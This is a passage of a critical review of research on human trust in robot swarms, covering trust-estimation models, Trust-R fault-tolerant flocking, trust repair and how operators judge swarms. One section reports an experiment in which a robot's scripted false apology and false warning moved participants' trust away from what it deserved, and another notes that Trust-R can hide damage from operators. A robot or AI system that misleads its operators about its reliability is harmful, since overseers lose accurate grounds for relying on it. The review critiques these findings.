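x ≈ 0.55 − 0.00055 × (1 + 0.0275) ≈ 0.5494.

The operator's command lowered the trust estimate by 0.05. The display lowered it by about 0.0006, which is roughly a hundredth of a point on the −10 to +10 slider that participants used.

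Later corrections are larger because the variance grows by nearly 0.001 every second and the display does little to reduce it. With the same coefficients, the variance would reach about 0.29 by the end of a five-minute trial, and the same displayed change would then move trust by about 0.015.

That growing variance is itself a problem. If every trust value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the variance would be about 0.083. The filter's variance exceeds that figure in under 80 seconds, and from then on it indicates more uncertainty than knowing only the range would give. A system that acted only when the variance was low would hardly ever act.

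The correction step is also flawed, because it treats a change on the screen as C times the current level of trust. In most uses of a Kalman filter, the measurement is a noisy reading of the hidden quantity, such as a radar reading of an aircraft's position. Here, a second in which nothing changes gives z = 0, the measurement expected when trust is zero, so the filter lowers its estimate slightly whenever the display is steady. This effect is tiny in the example, but it could add up over a trial if the coefficients were larger. Unlike Xu and Dudek's network, the equations do not keep the estimate between 0 and 1.

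### The ten-second lag

The fitted delays averaged around ten seconds. Li suggests three causes, which the model can't separate: the swarm takes time to respond, the operator takes time to notice, and trust may have to change by a certain amount before the operator moves the slider.

The experiment may have caused some of the delay. The software asked for a slider update every 30 seconds, so someone who moved the slider only when asked would react to events 15 seconds late on average, even if they noticed them immediately.

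The delay is also hard to estimate when the display has so little influence on the prediction. If a correction moves trust by only a thousandth, the prediction error is almost the same whether the model uses the display from two seconds ago or from twenty. Li searched from 0 to 30 seconds, so delays picked at random would have averaged 15. An average of about ten seconds is plausible for a swarm, but this analysis is weak evidence for it.

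### A comparison of prediction errors

Li compared the three models on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Average prediction error | Mixed-initiative | Manual | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Learned reward | 0.148 | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian network | 0.233 | 0.264 | 0.245 |

An error of 0.107 corresponds to about two points on the participants' slider. The Kalman filter had significantly lower errors than both other models at every level of autonomy. *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control* (Li, Lewis and Sycara, 2020) draws the same conclusion from the same experiment.

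The Bayesian network was at a disadvantage. Xu and Dudek designed it to use reports of trust gained and lost, which the swarm experiment did not collect. During testing, Li withheld participants' trust ratings from it, which was reasonable because the other models had to predict those ratings without being given them. Interventions were also less frequent than in Xu's experiment, so the network had less evidence. On Xu's own data, its error was 0.16 with three-second windows, well below any of its errors on the swarm data.

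The starting belief of Xu's network may also have affected its error. It begins with every level of trust equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. Participants in the manual swarm trials rated their trust at 5.09 on the slider, or 0.75 on the 0 to 1 scale. A model that guessed 0.5 throughout would have had an average error of at least 0.25, close to the network's 0.264. Li took the results for the two rival models from Nam and colleagues' 2020 paper, and the thesis does not explain what starting belief they gave the network.

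The Kalman filter, by contrast, began with each person's average rating from their first two trials. This is legitimate, since a real system could learn an operator's usual level of trust during training. But it is unclear how much of the filter's success comes from that average rather than the rest of the model.

The obvious check is to predict the average and never change it. Li does not report the error of such a constant guess. It depends on how much the person's ratings vary during the third trial and how far their new average has shifted:

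error² = variation² + shift².

Suppose a participant's trust ratings averaged 0.70 in the first two trials, then 0.75 in the third with a standard deviation of 0.09. Guessing 0.70 throughout the third trial would give an error of √(0.09² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.10, about the same as the Kalman filter's. These figures are invented but not extreme, and if real participants behaved like this, the filter's equations would add almost no accuracy over a constant guess.

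The way the experiment recorded trust makes a constant guess look even better. Most of the 300 one-second values from each trial are probably copies of an earlier rating. A model can therefore do well by predicting that the slider will stay still, but that prediction is no help in detecting when trust is about to fall.

The missing check also affects the interpretation. The filter performed about equally well at all three levels of autonomy, and Li infers that the swarm's appearance influences trust most because it is the only input common to all three levels. But the person's own average is also common to all three and could explain the similarity just as easily.

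### When trust falls faster than it rises

People often lose trust more quickly than they regain it. A linear model with the same coefficient for good and poor performance can't fully represent this, so Williams and colleagues use a *switched* linear model, which has a separate set of coefficients for each. They fitted it to data from the 51 participants in their survivor-search experiment.

In either case, the model updates trust, T, as follows:

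next T = A·T + B·P + G.

P is the swarm's recent performance. A determines how much of the current trust carries over, B determines how strongly trust responds to performance, and G adds a constant amount. Four other sets of coefficients apply only when trust is within 0.1 percentage points of 0% or 100%, to keep it from leaving the scale.

The model measures performance by comparing the rate at which the swarm has recently found survivors with half its average rate since the session began. For example, a swarm that has found 12 survivors in 240 seconds has averaged one every 20 seconds, and half that rate is one every 40 seconds. Finding one survivor in the last 30 seconds would therefore count as good performance, even though the swarm has slowed down. Williams and colleagues chose the length of the recent period by trying ten values between 5 and 120 seconds and keeping the one that best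 fitted the first session.

They fitted the model in three ways: to each person separately, to everyone at once, and to clusters of similar people. An algorithm formed the clusters by comparing people's values of A under poor and good performance:

| | Ambivalent | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 59.2% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| A, poor performance | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
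| A, good performance | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.971 |
| B, poor performance | 24.2 | −2.72 | 202 |
| B, good performance | 8.88 | −4.78 | 114 |

These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which makes 49 rather than 51. Williams and colleagues do not explain the difference.

A determines how quickly trust settles. With P at zero, trust stops changing when it reaches G/(1 − A). In the pessimistic cluster, G is 0.932 under poor performance, so trust moves towards about 0.932/0.012 = 78%, closing 1.2% of the remaining gap at each step. Under good performance it closes only 0.3% per step. If trust starts above 78%, it therefore adjusts downward about four times as fast as upward. In the optimistic cluster, by contrast, trust adjusts fastest when the swarm performs well.

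By this measure, about 41% of participants responded unevenly, but the share depends on which coefficient is compared. The ambivalent majority's values of A are almost equal, but its B is 24.2 for a shortfall in performance and 8.88 for a surplus, so a shortfall moves trust 2.7 times as much as an equal surplus does. Williams and colleagues mention this difference and consider it a reason to use a switched model.

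Both B values for the pessimistic cluster are negative, which means that finding survivors faster lowers trust, other things being equal. This seems implausible for a third of the participants. More likely, their trust depended on something other than the number of survivors found, or each person's single training session contained too little information to estimate the effect.

### Whether the clusters predict better

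Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second. They compared the models by the largest mean squared error for any participant, which was highest for the population model, lower for the individual models, and lowest for the pessimistic and optimistic cluster models. They attribute the cluster models' advantage over the individual models to overfitting, since a person's second session often differed from their first and a model trained on several similar people is less sensitive to one person's quirks.

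That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison favours small clusters. The population model's maximum error is taken over all 49 people, while the optimistic cluster's is taken over only about four, who are less likely to include someone whose trust is very hard to predict with any model. A fairer test would apply the population, individual and cluster models to the same four people and compare the models' average errors.

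Williams and colleagues also did not compare their switched model with an otherwise identical unswitched one, so they have not shown that allowing for uneven responses improves predictions. A constant guess would have been another useful benchmark, as with the Kalman filter, because the model started each session from a fresh questionnaire score.

Clusters could still be useful because a short trial might be enough to identify a new operator's group, whereas fitting a full personal model takes much more data. But the clustering algorithm always produces as many groups as the researchers specify. Williams and colleagues chose three because larger numbers left some people in groups of their own. Repeating the analysis with new participants would show whether the three types are real or just convenient divisions of a continuous range.

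### What uneven responses do over a mission

A person can lose trust in a robot faster than they gain it and still end up trusting an unreliable one. For Xu's participant, trust falls by 0.0089 in a window of continued failure and rises by 0.0064 in a window of success, with a small extra change whenever the robot switches between failure and success. These extra changes cancel out over a long mission, so trust rises on average if the robot succeeds in more than 0.0089/0.0153 = 58% of windows. By this rule alone, a robot that worked 60% of the time would eventually earn complete trust. Only the person's interventions could lead the network to a lower estimate.

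*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* found a similar effect in simulated people. Each failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, yet the ratio of trust lost to trust gained over a whole scenario was between 0.07 and 0.55, well below the ratio of about 1.5 expected from earlier research. Trust repair after failures kept the losses from accumulating. The result depends on the simulation's rules, but it suggests that an operator's reaction to one failure may not predict their final level of trust.

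Guo and Yang instead represent uneven responses to success and failure with two running totals, α for evidence in the robot's favour and β for evidence against it. Expected trust is α/(α + β). A success adds to α, and a failure usually adds a larger amount to β. If α is 6 and β is 4, trust is 0.60, and a failure worth 2 lowers it to 6/12 = 0.50. After ten times as much experience, with totals of 60 and 40, the same failure lowers trust only to 60/102, or about 0.59. Trust therefore becomes steadier as the person gains experience, an effect the Kalman filter does not reproduce.

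The model had an error of 0.072 on data from 39 people who each supervised four drones. This is lower than any error in Li's comparison, but the tasks differed, so the errors can't be compared directly. The participants fell into three types: some updated their trust much as the model assumes, some had trust that swung back and forth, and some remained distrustful. These types do not match the three clusters found by Williams and colleagues, although both studies found people whose trust was slow to build.

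Applying this approach to a swarm would require defining success, but a flock crossing a field may go for minutes without clearly succeeding or failing. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) addresses a related problem by updating trust at every step of a task with a continuous score, rather than with a single judgement at the end. An algorithm learns the scoring rule, so engineers don't have to write it. For a swarm, the score would also have to allow for neglect benevolence, or the model would lower its trust estimate whenever the robots needed a few seconds to line up.

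### How accurate an estimate needs to be

The Kalman filter's error of about 0.1 is large compared with the changes in trust that a system might need to detect. In the 2018 experiment, average trust differed by 0.13 between manual and autonomous control, on a scale of 0 to 1. Participants' trust was only 0.016 lower when they were correcting a manually controlled swarm than at other times. A system could not detect a drop that small from the level of the estimate alone.

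A model with steady errors could still be useful. If it always estimated an operator's trust 0.1 too high, it would get the level wrong but might detect every drop. A model that gets the average right but misses every change could have the same root mean square error. For a system meant to react to falling trust, researchers should also report how many real drops the model detects, how long it takes to detect them, and how often it raises a false alarm. No published study of a swarm model reports such results.

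False alarms can cause a system to hand over control unnecessarily. Suppose an operator's trust falls by 0.2 in one minute out of 20, and a model detects 80% of those drops but also signals a drop in 10% of the other minutes. In 1,000 minutes it would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A system that handed over control at every alarm would usually be responding to a drop that had not happened.

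## Swarms that change their behaviour in response to trust

Falling trust could trigger a handover of control, but a swarm could also treat low trust as a sign that something is wrong and change how its robots move. Orozco and Artemiadis consider this one of the main reasons to measure trust, since the measurements could lead to controllers that adapt to the operator.

Operators who lose trust in a swarm are likely to intervene. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) warn in *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams* that inappropriate interventions make human-swarm cooperation less effective. If the swarm corrects itself early enough, the operator has less reason to interrupt it.

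The operator may also notice problems that the robots can't detect. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) gives the example of an ant mill, in which each robot follows the one in front and the whole group circles. The robots all behave alike, so software that looks for odd behaviour finds nothing, but a person watching the screen would quickly see the problem.

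### How Trust-R limits a faulty robot's influence

*Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced trust-aware reflective control (Trust-R), a method that originally corrected only a swarm's heading. Pang and Liu extended it to emergencies, where a sudden change of task also causes errors in speed and position.

Ordinary flocking spreads faults because each robot averages its motion with that of its neighbours. A drone with a worn motor, or one that the wind has pushed off course, gives its neighbours misleading information, and they pass the error on when they adjust their own motion. Jia (2021) explains in *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* that the swarm can then fly in the wrong direction or break apart.

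Trust-R replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Each robot i has a trust value gᵢ, which is higher for robots whose behaviour people trust more. For every pair of robots within communication range, the method calculates a communication quality:

f = ½(gᵢ + gⱼ) · η · exp(−γ(d − ρ)/(R − ρ)).

Here d is the distance between the two robots and R is the communication range. Within a shorter distance ρ, the link is at its best and the exponential factor is 1. Beyond ρ, the quality falls at a rate set by γ, and at R it drops to zero. The factor η reduces the quality further for pairs that include a faulty robot. Each robot then scales these qualities, together with a value for itself, so that they add up to 1, and uses the results as weights when it averages its own motion with its neighbours'.

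For example, in a group of four drones flying close together, three are healthy and fly straight ahead, while the fourth is stuck on a heading 40 degrees to the right. With plain averaging, each healthy drone turns 10 degrees to the right in the first round. Now suppose the healthy drones have a trust value of 1 and the stuck one has a value of 0, while η is 1 between healthy drones and 0.4 between a healthy drone and the stuck one. The quality of a link to the stuck drone is then ½ × (1 + 0) × 0.4 = 0.2, and its weight is 0.2/3.2, or about 6%, so each healthy drone turns 2.5 degrees. Without η the turn would be 5.7 degrees, because the formula averages the two robots' trust values, and a healthy drone's link to a completely distrusted robot therefore keeps half the normal quality.

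Small errors still build up if the fault is permanent. Without other guidance, the healthy drones would eventually drift all the way to 40 degrees under either rule, getting halfway there after three rounds of plain averaging or eleven rounds of Trust-R. To help prevent this, a few leader robots have the destination and keep steering towards it, and the swarm can leave a severely faulty robot behind.

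### Trust between robots and trust in the swarm

The trust value in these formulas is more like an estimate of how reliable a robot's information is. It differs from the operator's trust in the swarm because a robot has no attitude towards its neighbours and nothing to lose if they fail.

Pang and Liu connect trust and swarm behaviour in a loop. The operator watches the swarm and rates both the individual robots and the whole group, for example as low, medium or high. These ratings determine the trust values, which change how strongly each robot follows its neighbours. The swarm then moves closer to the way the operator expects, and the operator trusts it more.

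The trust feedback loop depends on the operator blaming the right robot, which is hard even in a small group. Pang and Liu asked people to find the one failed drone among six. In one scenario, 11% singled it out and 51% picked a group of drones that included it. In the other, the figures were 17% and 41%.

A wrong rating can be worse than no rating. If the operator in the four-drone example gives a healthy drone a trust value of 0 and the stuck drone a value of 1, the other two healthy drones will turn 12.5 degrees in the first round, compared with 10 degrees under plain averaging.

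Trust-R would not solve the ant mill either. All the robots behave the same way, so the operator would presumably give them all the same low rating. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 would then largely cancel out the ratings, and the robots would go on averaging much as before.

A swarm can also estimate trust between robots without human ratings. *SHIELD* (2026) describes a system that protects drone swarms from attacks such as false satellite-navigation signals. The system scores drones by how consistently they behave and quarantines the unreliable ones. The uncertainty measure that affects these scores also determines when the system refers a decision to the operator. This seems a better use of a person's limited attention than having them rate every robot. Pang and Liu compared Trust-R only with plain averaging, so their results can't show whether human ratings improve on automatic fault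 detection.

### What the experiments found

Pang and Liu tested Trust-R with six simulated drones, one of which had a damaged motor that pushed it sideways and limited it to 40% or 70% of its maximum speed. The drones either finished inspecting one area and moved on to another, or had to break off an inspection and fly to a car accident. The two scenarios, two levels of damage and two control methods gave eight situations. Fifty people recruited online watched a video of each, said whether a fault had occurred and rated their trust from 1 to 5.

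| | New inspection, plain averaging | New inspection, Trust-R | Car accident, plain averaging | Car accident, Trust-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading error | 40° | 3° | 19° | 4° |
| Final distance from target | 20.6 m | 2.0 m | 9.8 m | 3.2 m |
| Mean trust rating | 1.94 | 3.83 | 2.18 | 4.08 |

The swarm flew much more accurately with Trust-R, and people trusted it more. The differences in trust are so large that they are unlikely to be due to chance, although the statistical test treated each person's ratings as if they came from different people.

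However, the experiment tested only part of the loop. Participants watched recordings, and the trust values came from an earlier study, so nobody's ratings changed what the drones did. An operator who had to rate robots during a real emergency might be slower and less accurate. It is also unclear how the method would perform in a larger swarm with several faults.

Participants were less likely to report a fault when the swarm used Trust-R, even though the damaged drone was still flying with the group. In the car-accident scenario, people trusted the swarm without Trust-R less when the damage was worse, but with Trust-R the severity of the damage made no significant difference to trust. That may be reasonable for a single flight, since the swarm arrived close to its target either way, but a swarm with one of its six drones disabled has less spare capacity if another fails. By hiding the damage,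 Trust-R could lead an operator to send the swarm on a longer mission than it can manage.

The ratings also cannot show whether trust had returned to the right level, because the experiment did not include an undamaged swarm for comparison. The 2019 study of trust repair by Liu, Cai and colleagues did include one. They simulated swarms with internal faults and external disturbances, and found that their repair method restored trust to a level between that of a normal swarm and a faulty one. That is roughly the right level if the repair is incomplete, because an operator whose trust recovered completely might be overlooking the remaining fault.

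### Learning from a few trust ratings

Nobody can rate every robot throughout a mission. In *Synthesized Trust Learning from Limited Human Feedback for Human-Load-Reduced Multi-Robot Deployments*, Pang, Huang and Liu (2021) therefore trained a neural network to predict how much people would trust a team of drones. They aim to have the team monitor itself and call for help only in critical situations.

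Ten people watched six simulated drones search a city for victims. They rated their trust in individual runs on a five-level scale from −1 to 1, and compared pairs of runs. The network used three features of each run: the team's average speed, its formation and the variance of its headings.

The network learns from the ratings first and then from the comparisons. If it predicts trust levels T₁ and T₂ for two runs, it calculates the probability that a person will prefer the first as

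1/(1 + e^(T₂ − T₁)).

If two runs both have a predicted trust of 0.5, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If people prefer the first, training raises its predicted trust and lowers the second's. A penalty keeps both predictions close to their earlier values so that the network retains what it learned from the ratings.

To save people's time, the method also chooses which runs they rate, a technique called active learning. It looks for runs that differ from those the network has already seen and whose predicted trust falls between two levels of the scale. For example, a person's rating would be especially informative for a run with a predicted trust of 0.25, halfway between 0 and 0.5.

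With 60 ratings, the network predicted the trust level correctly in about 75% of test cases. Choosing 20 of those ratings by active learning raised this to 80%. In another test, adding 40 comparisons to 60 ratings raised accuracy from 70% to 75% for trust levels and from 87.5% to 92.5% for preferences.

These gains are modest and uncertain. A network trained on 60 ordinary ratings scored about 75% in one test and 70% in the other, a difference as large as either improvement. The comparisons also required 40 extra answers from participants, so the experiment doesn't show that comparisons were more useful than 40 extra ratings.

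Even an accurate network would predict only how much people trust the swarm, and that trust may be misplaced. If participants gave high ratings to drones that flew in a neat formation but missed victims, the network would learn to rate such drones highly too, and the drones would carry on without calling for help. To prevent this, designers would also need to train or test the network on how well each run had gone.

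### Repairing the fault or reassuring the operator

Trust repair usually means restoring trust after a failure. It is sound if it removes the cause of the failure or corrects a false belief that the swarm has failed, but misleading if it only reassures the operator about a swarm that is no more reliable than before. Trust-R at least changes how the robots move, whereas an apology or a promise changes nothing about the swarm.

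Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, show that words can easily move trust in the wrong direction. In their online game, participants searched a simulated building alongside a single robot for ten rounds. Each gold star added 100 points and each red circle subtracted 100. At the end of each round, before seeing what the robot had found, participants decided whether to add its findings to the team's score. The robot gained points in every round for some participants and lost points in every round for others.

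After the third round, the bad robot apologised and promised to do better. The number of participants who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18, but the robot lost another 100 points in the next round. The good robot warned that it would not be able to identify targets accurately. The number who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13, but the robot gained 300 points in the next round, more than in any previous round.

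Perkins and colleagues call such messages trust calibration cues and conclude that they can reliably shift trust in the intended direction. But both messages were false and moved trust away from the level the robot warranted. The apology is direct evidence that trust repair can cause overtrust.

These results are preliminary because the groups were small and Perkins and colleagues report no statistical test of the changes. Participants also began to ignore the messages after two rounds, but even a short-lived effect could be dangerous in an emergency, where the operator may have only one important decision to make.

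The same kind of message can improve calibration if it is true. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, list methods a team might use, including "trust dampening", such as a timely warning that a task may be too difficult for a robot. A swarm's interface could report that 12 of its 40 drones have lost their cameras, even if the group still looks healthy. When Trust-R isolates a drone, the interface could show the operator that this has happened and how much capacity remains. These reports might lower the operator's trust, which would be justified because the swarm has become less capable.

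Words are an unreliable way to restore trust. Webb and Hunt cite a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, explanations and promises, with none clearly better than the others. Apologies worked better when they came soon after the failure, and explanations worked less well when the failure was severe.

### When to leave distrust alone

Some distrust does not need repair. An operator who correctly expects a swarm to succeed 40% of the time does not undertrust it, and raising that operator's trust would make their calibration worse.

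Perkins and colleagues focus mainly on a different case, in which a person seems to distrust a robot but is really angry, frustrated or distracted. They propose that the robot should then "respect" the person's state and not try to change it. Further messages would only add to the person's mental load.

To recognise such cases, the robot would predict the person's trust from its successes and failures and from the messages it has sent. If it has performed well and tried to repair trust, but the person still rejects its help, it would infer an outside cause. Perkins and colleagues have not yet tested this.

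The swarm's inference about why the operator distrusts it could easily be wrong, because the operator may have information the robots lack. Suppose a search swarm records an area as covered, but the operator can see that fog has made the pictures useless. The swarm's model would count the search as a success and attribute the operator's distrust to frustration. Leaving the operator alone would do no harm in this case, but the swarm would miss a serious problem with its search. It would be better to let the operator report the reason for their distrust, perhaps with a single button, and use the report to check the robots' data.

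### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose *trust satisficing*, which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. They argue that repairing trust after a failure is too narrow a goal. The level of trust a task requires can change even if the operator's trust does not.

Suppose an operator's trust in a search swarm stays at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be enough for mapping an empty building, which might require 0.5, but too little for flying close to evacuees, which might require 0.9. The swarm has not failed, so there is nothing to repair. Evidence that the drones keep a safe distance from people could still raise the operator's trust, or the operator could take over the steering so that the task requires less trust in the swarm's decisions.

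The proposal starts before the mission, when the team would learn how the robots make decisions and agree on when the level of autonomy should change. During the mission, the system would estimate trust from behaviour, such as how often people override a robot, and respond if trust was too low for the next task. Afterwards, the team would use the records to examine whether other responses would have worked better.

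Planning changes of control in advance seems sensible whatever one thinks about measuring trust, because it gives the operator an agreed reason to take over that does not depend on how worried they feel at that moment.

Estimating trust during the mission is harder. Webb and Hunt suggest that each robot in a small human-robot team could maintain one model of its trust in its teammates and another of their trust in it. In a swarm of 40 robots, this would require 1,560 estimates of the robots' trust in one another and another 1,560 of the trust other robots have in them, even before including any humans. A swarm would probably need a single estimate of the operator's trust in the whole group instead, and that estimate would be as uncertain as those from existing models.

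Treating the trust a task requires as a target is also risky, because a mission may need more trust than the swarm deserves. If the drones cannot fly safely near evacuees, an operator whose trust reaches 0.95 trusts them far too much, even though that level is enough for the task. Webb and Hunt therefore include methods to lower trust when a robot is poorly suited to a task. These methods work only if the system has a good estimate of its own abilities, separate from its estimate of the operator's trust. Without one, the system should offer the operator more control before it tries to make them more confident.

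### Trust in teams formed at short notice

Emergency crews may have to work with robots they have never seen. Without a shared history, they need *swift trust*, a provisional trust that lets a new team start work immediately. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) describes how this trust can rest on the surroundings, a person's general tendency to trust, how the robots look and move, and what people have heard about the robots or their suppliers.

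One study tested swift trust with 22 people in a former department store in Bristol. Each participant searched for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots and could complete some inspections only by calling one of them over. Experimenters secretly drove both robots by remote control. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding to calls for three minutes.

Participants' initial impressions had little to do with how the robots had performed. One participant thought they were just toys, while another compared them to Mars rovers and assumed that clever engineers had built them. A third trusted the robots, reasoning that the university would not have brought people in to use a machine it expected to fail. That may be a reasonable guess, but it is weak evidence of whether a robot will respond when somebody calls it.

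After the search, participants who had experienced the interruption trusted the robots significantly less than those who had not. The interrupted group sent the robots about 35 messages on average, compared with about 12 in the other group, and completed more inspections on their own. The tablet had warned of a possible communications problem when the interruption began, and some participants blamed a technical fault. Others called the robots rude or selfish, partly because the tablet showed the message "Robot is unavailable" when they called one.

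However, the interruption did not significantly reduce the number of inspections that participants completed with a robot. They may have relied on the robots again because they had no other way to finish the job. Reliance can therefore return before trust does, so a system that measured trust only by how often people used the robots would miss the drop in trust.

Participants completed the trust questionnaire only before and after the search, so the evidence that trust recovered comes from interviews. Trust also had little time to recover, since the average search ended about two and a half minutes after the robots started responding again. Some participants said they trusted the robots again, but less than before. One said they would go back to "half trust", because they now knew the robots could cut out for a long time.

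## Whether people judge a swarm by its results or its appearance

A supervisor can judge a swarm by its results, such as the number of targets it has found, or by its appearance on the screen. Appearance includes whether the robots point the same way, how far they have spread out and whether some have stopped.

A swarm's appearance does not always match its results. A tidy flock might cross a field and miss most of the targets, while a ragged one finds nearly all of them. An operator who judges by appearance will overtrust the first swarm and may abandon the second. That operator is also likely to interrupt a healthy swarm just after a command, when its robots are still lining up.

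Judging a swarm by its appearance is sometimes reasonable. If scattered headings usually mean the robots have lost contact with one another, an operator has good reason to worry before the results get worse. Trust becomes miscalibrated when the operator gives a visible feature more weight than its connection with results justifies.

### Ratings that followed alignment

In their 2017 search experiment, Nam and colleagues found that operators tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they could not clearly see how well it was performing. In later work on levels of autonomy, they explained that trust ratings during the search task were most strongly associated with how well the robots' headings aligned and how thinly the swarm was spread.

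*Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) gives figures from a very similar experiment, possibly the same one. Twenty-two people steered 32 simulated robots through three five-minute searches for 100 hidden targets. A target counted only after the robots had observed it long enough, which took one robot 20 seconds or five robots four seconds. Participants rated their trust from −10 to +10, at least every 30 seconds in the first two searches and after every command in the third.

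Heading variance accounted for 18.7% of the variation in trust between trials, and trust tended to be lower when the robots' headings varied more. The number of targets found accounted for only 4.5% and swarm size for about 4%, and neither association was statistically significant.

There is only weak evidence that alignment matters four times as much as results. The test statistics imply that the analysis treated about 53 trials as independent, although they came from 22 people. The statistics also imply correlations with trust of about −0.45 for heading variance and 0.25 for targets found. Even if all 53 trials were independent, a difference in strength that large could easily arise by chance.

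Low trust may also have caused some of the disorder. Each new heading scatters the robots for a few seconds, so an operator who distrusts the swarm and keeps correcting it will make it look more disordered. Distrust and heading variance would then rise together even if disorder had no effect on trust.

The screen showed a running count of targets, so it is also unclear in what sense participants could not perceive the results. They probably had nothing to compare the count with. Forty targets after three minutes may be excellent or poor, depending on how many were within reach, and a novice can't tell which. A flock whose robots point in all directions looks wrong even to someone who has no other flock to compare it with.

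Walker also introduced faults in two of the three searches, five times in each, by weakening the robots' tendency to align. Participants' trust ratings and the number of targets they found did not differ significantly between searches with and without faults. This fits either explanation of trust, since the faults may have been too mild to change how the swarm looked or how well it searched.

### The swarm's appearance when people corrected it

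Nam and colleagues also compared the state of the swarm when participants were correcting its heading with its state during the rest of the trial:

| | Manual, correcting | Manual, other times | Mixed-initiative, correcting | Mixed-initiative, other times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading variance | 13.64 | 12.91 | 14.20 | 16.79 |
| Convex hull area (m²) | 2,160 | 2,229 | 3,078 | 2,738 |
| Targets found so far | 40.5 | 39.8 | 38.9 | 35.2 |

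In the manual trials, participants corrected the swarm when its headings were slightly more varied and it covered slightly less ground. Nam and colleagues suggest that people prefer a spread-out swarm because it can search a larger area. Both differences reversed under mixed-initiative control. The researchers think participants were then working against the autonomous search, and that this left the robots less aligned and apparently more bunched together.

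A simpler explanation for the reversal is that nearly all corrections came during manual search, because drawing a new heading put the swarm under manual control. In the mixed-initiative trials, heading variance averaged 13.99 during manual search and 21.17 during autonomous search. Participants used the autonomous search 38% of the time, so the average over a whole trial should have been about 0.62 × 13.99 + 0.38 × 21.17 = 16.7. The manual-search and whole-trial averages almost match the 14.20 and 16.79 in the table. The areas follow the same pattern, at 3,026 square metres during manual search and about 2,800 overall. The reversal is therefore very weak evidence about which kind of swarm people distrust.

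Nam and colleagues give these heading variances in radians, but the variance of angles measured within a single turn can't exceed about 10 squared radians. The values must be on some other scale, so only the comparisons between them are useful.

The evidence on size is mixed, even within Walker's experiment. Trust seems to have been slightly higher in trials where the swarm covered more ground. In the third search, however, the swarm was larger when participants gave commands while distrusting it. Size may matter only because disorder in the robots' headings is easier to see when they are close together. The evidence on alignment is more consistent, because distrustful commands also came when headings were more varied.

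### The damaged swarm that found the most targets

A 2020 experiment contrasted appearance with results more sharply. Participants watched recordings of swarms searching for targets, then rated their intention to rely on each swarm in a future search. Hamdan and colleagues report that all participants saw the same six recordings, in which between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. Participants could not steer the swarms, and their pay did not depend on what the swarms found.

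Participants were least willing to rely on the swarm that lost half its robots, even though it found the most targets. They knew the aim was to collect targets, so the visible damage seems to have influenced them more than the results did.

That was not necessarily an error, because participants were rating a future mission. One good run is weak evidence of how the next will go, whereas losing half the robots probably makes a swarm less capable. Suppose a nearly intact swarm finds 30 targets on average and a half-disabled one finds 24, each with a standard deviation of 6. The half-disabled swarm would still find more targets in about a quarter of paired runs. An operator who saw one of those runs would be right to choose the nearly intact swarm for the next mission.

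Each level of damage was also shown in only one recording, so any accident in that recording affected every participant's rating. If the half-disabled swarm happened to wander into a rich area, or looked ragged for some unrelated reason, recruiting more people would not remove the effect. People's intentions to rely on a swarm were higher after 5% or 15% losses than after 20% or 50%, but the same difference apparently did not appear for the swarm with 10% losses. This suggests that the recordings differed in more than the amount of damage.

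Hamdan and colleagues let people steer a swarm and paid them for each target, and found that the level of damage had no significant effect on trust. The small sample may be one reason. Another may be that payment drew people's attention to the target count, which their screen showed alongside the failures.

### Judging how many robots have failed

People are poor at judging how badly a swarm is damaged. In a 2021 online experiment, participants watched 21 simulated flocks in random order, each for 30 seconds. Varying proportions of the robots stopped following the group's heading. The researchers measured whether participants detected the failure, how accurately they estimated its extent and how confident they were in their estimates.

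The proportion of faulty robots affected all three measures, but the researchers found no evidence of the linear effect they had expected on any of them. One possible reason is that a few faulty robots stand out against an orderly flock, but when many are faulty there is no orderly flock to compare them with. Detection would then be easiest at some intermediate proportion of faulty robots.

Participants' written answers gave preliminary evidence that many used the same strategies to judge when robots had failed and how many had failed. Shared strategies would help with training if they worked, but if they don't, a second operator who checks the first one's judgement is likely to make the same mistake.

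Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Detecting Swarm Degradation* and again concluded that people were not competent at detecting or estimating this kind of failure. They also found that the way the simulated robots clustered correlated with the swarm's reliability, so the robots' arrangement contains useful information about the swarm's health that people miss. An interface could display the clusters, but Capiola and colleagues say the cluster analysis needs more work before it can run in real time.

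These results are consistent with the low ratings of damaged swarms in 2020, since a vague sense that something is wrong is enough to lower a rating. To calibrate their trust, however, operators need to judge how severe the damage is. A swarm that has lost 5% of its robots can probably finish its mission and one that has lost 25% perhaps can't, so an operator who sees only "some damage" in both will misjudge at least one.

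### Equal performance in the cloakroom

The Bristol cloakroom study, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust*, concludes from questionnaires and eye-tracking that trust depends mainly on performance and reliability, rather than motion. The search experiments led to the opposite conclusion.

The study's design can't show that performance drives trust. Keeping performance equal in the two conditions was the right way to isolate the effect of motion, but a factor that stays the same can't explain a difference in trust. Testing the effect of performance would have required making some swarms slower or having them bring back the wrong coat.

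The evidence that people judge a swarm by its performance presumably comes from participants' own answers. For example, those who considered the swarm reliable may also have said that they trusted it. These answers are relevant, but someone who simply likes a swarm may rate it highly on every question. Eye-tracking can show which robots people watched, but that alone doesn't show why they trusted them.

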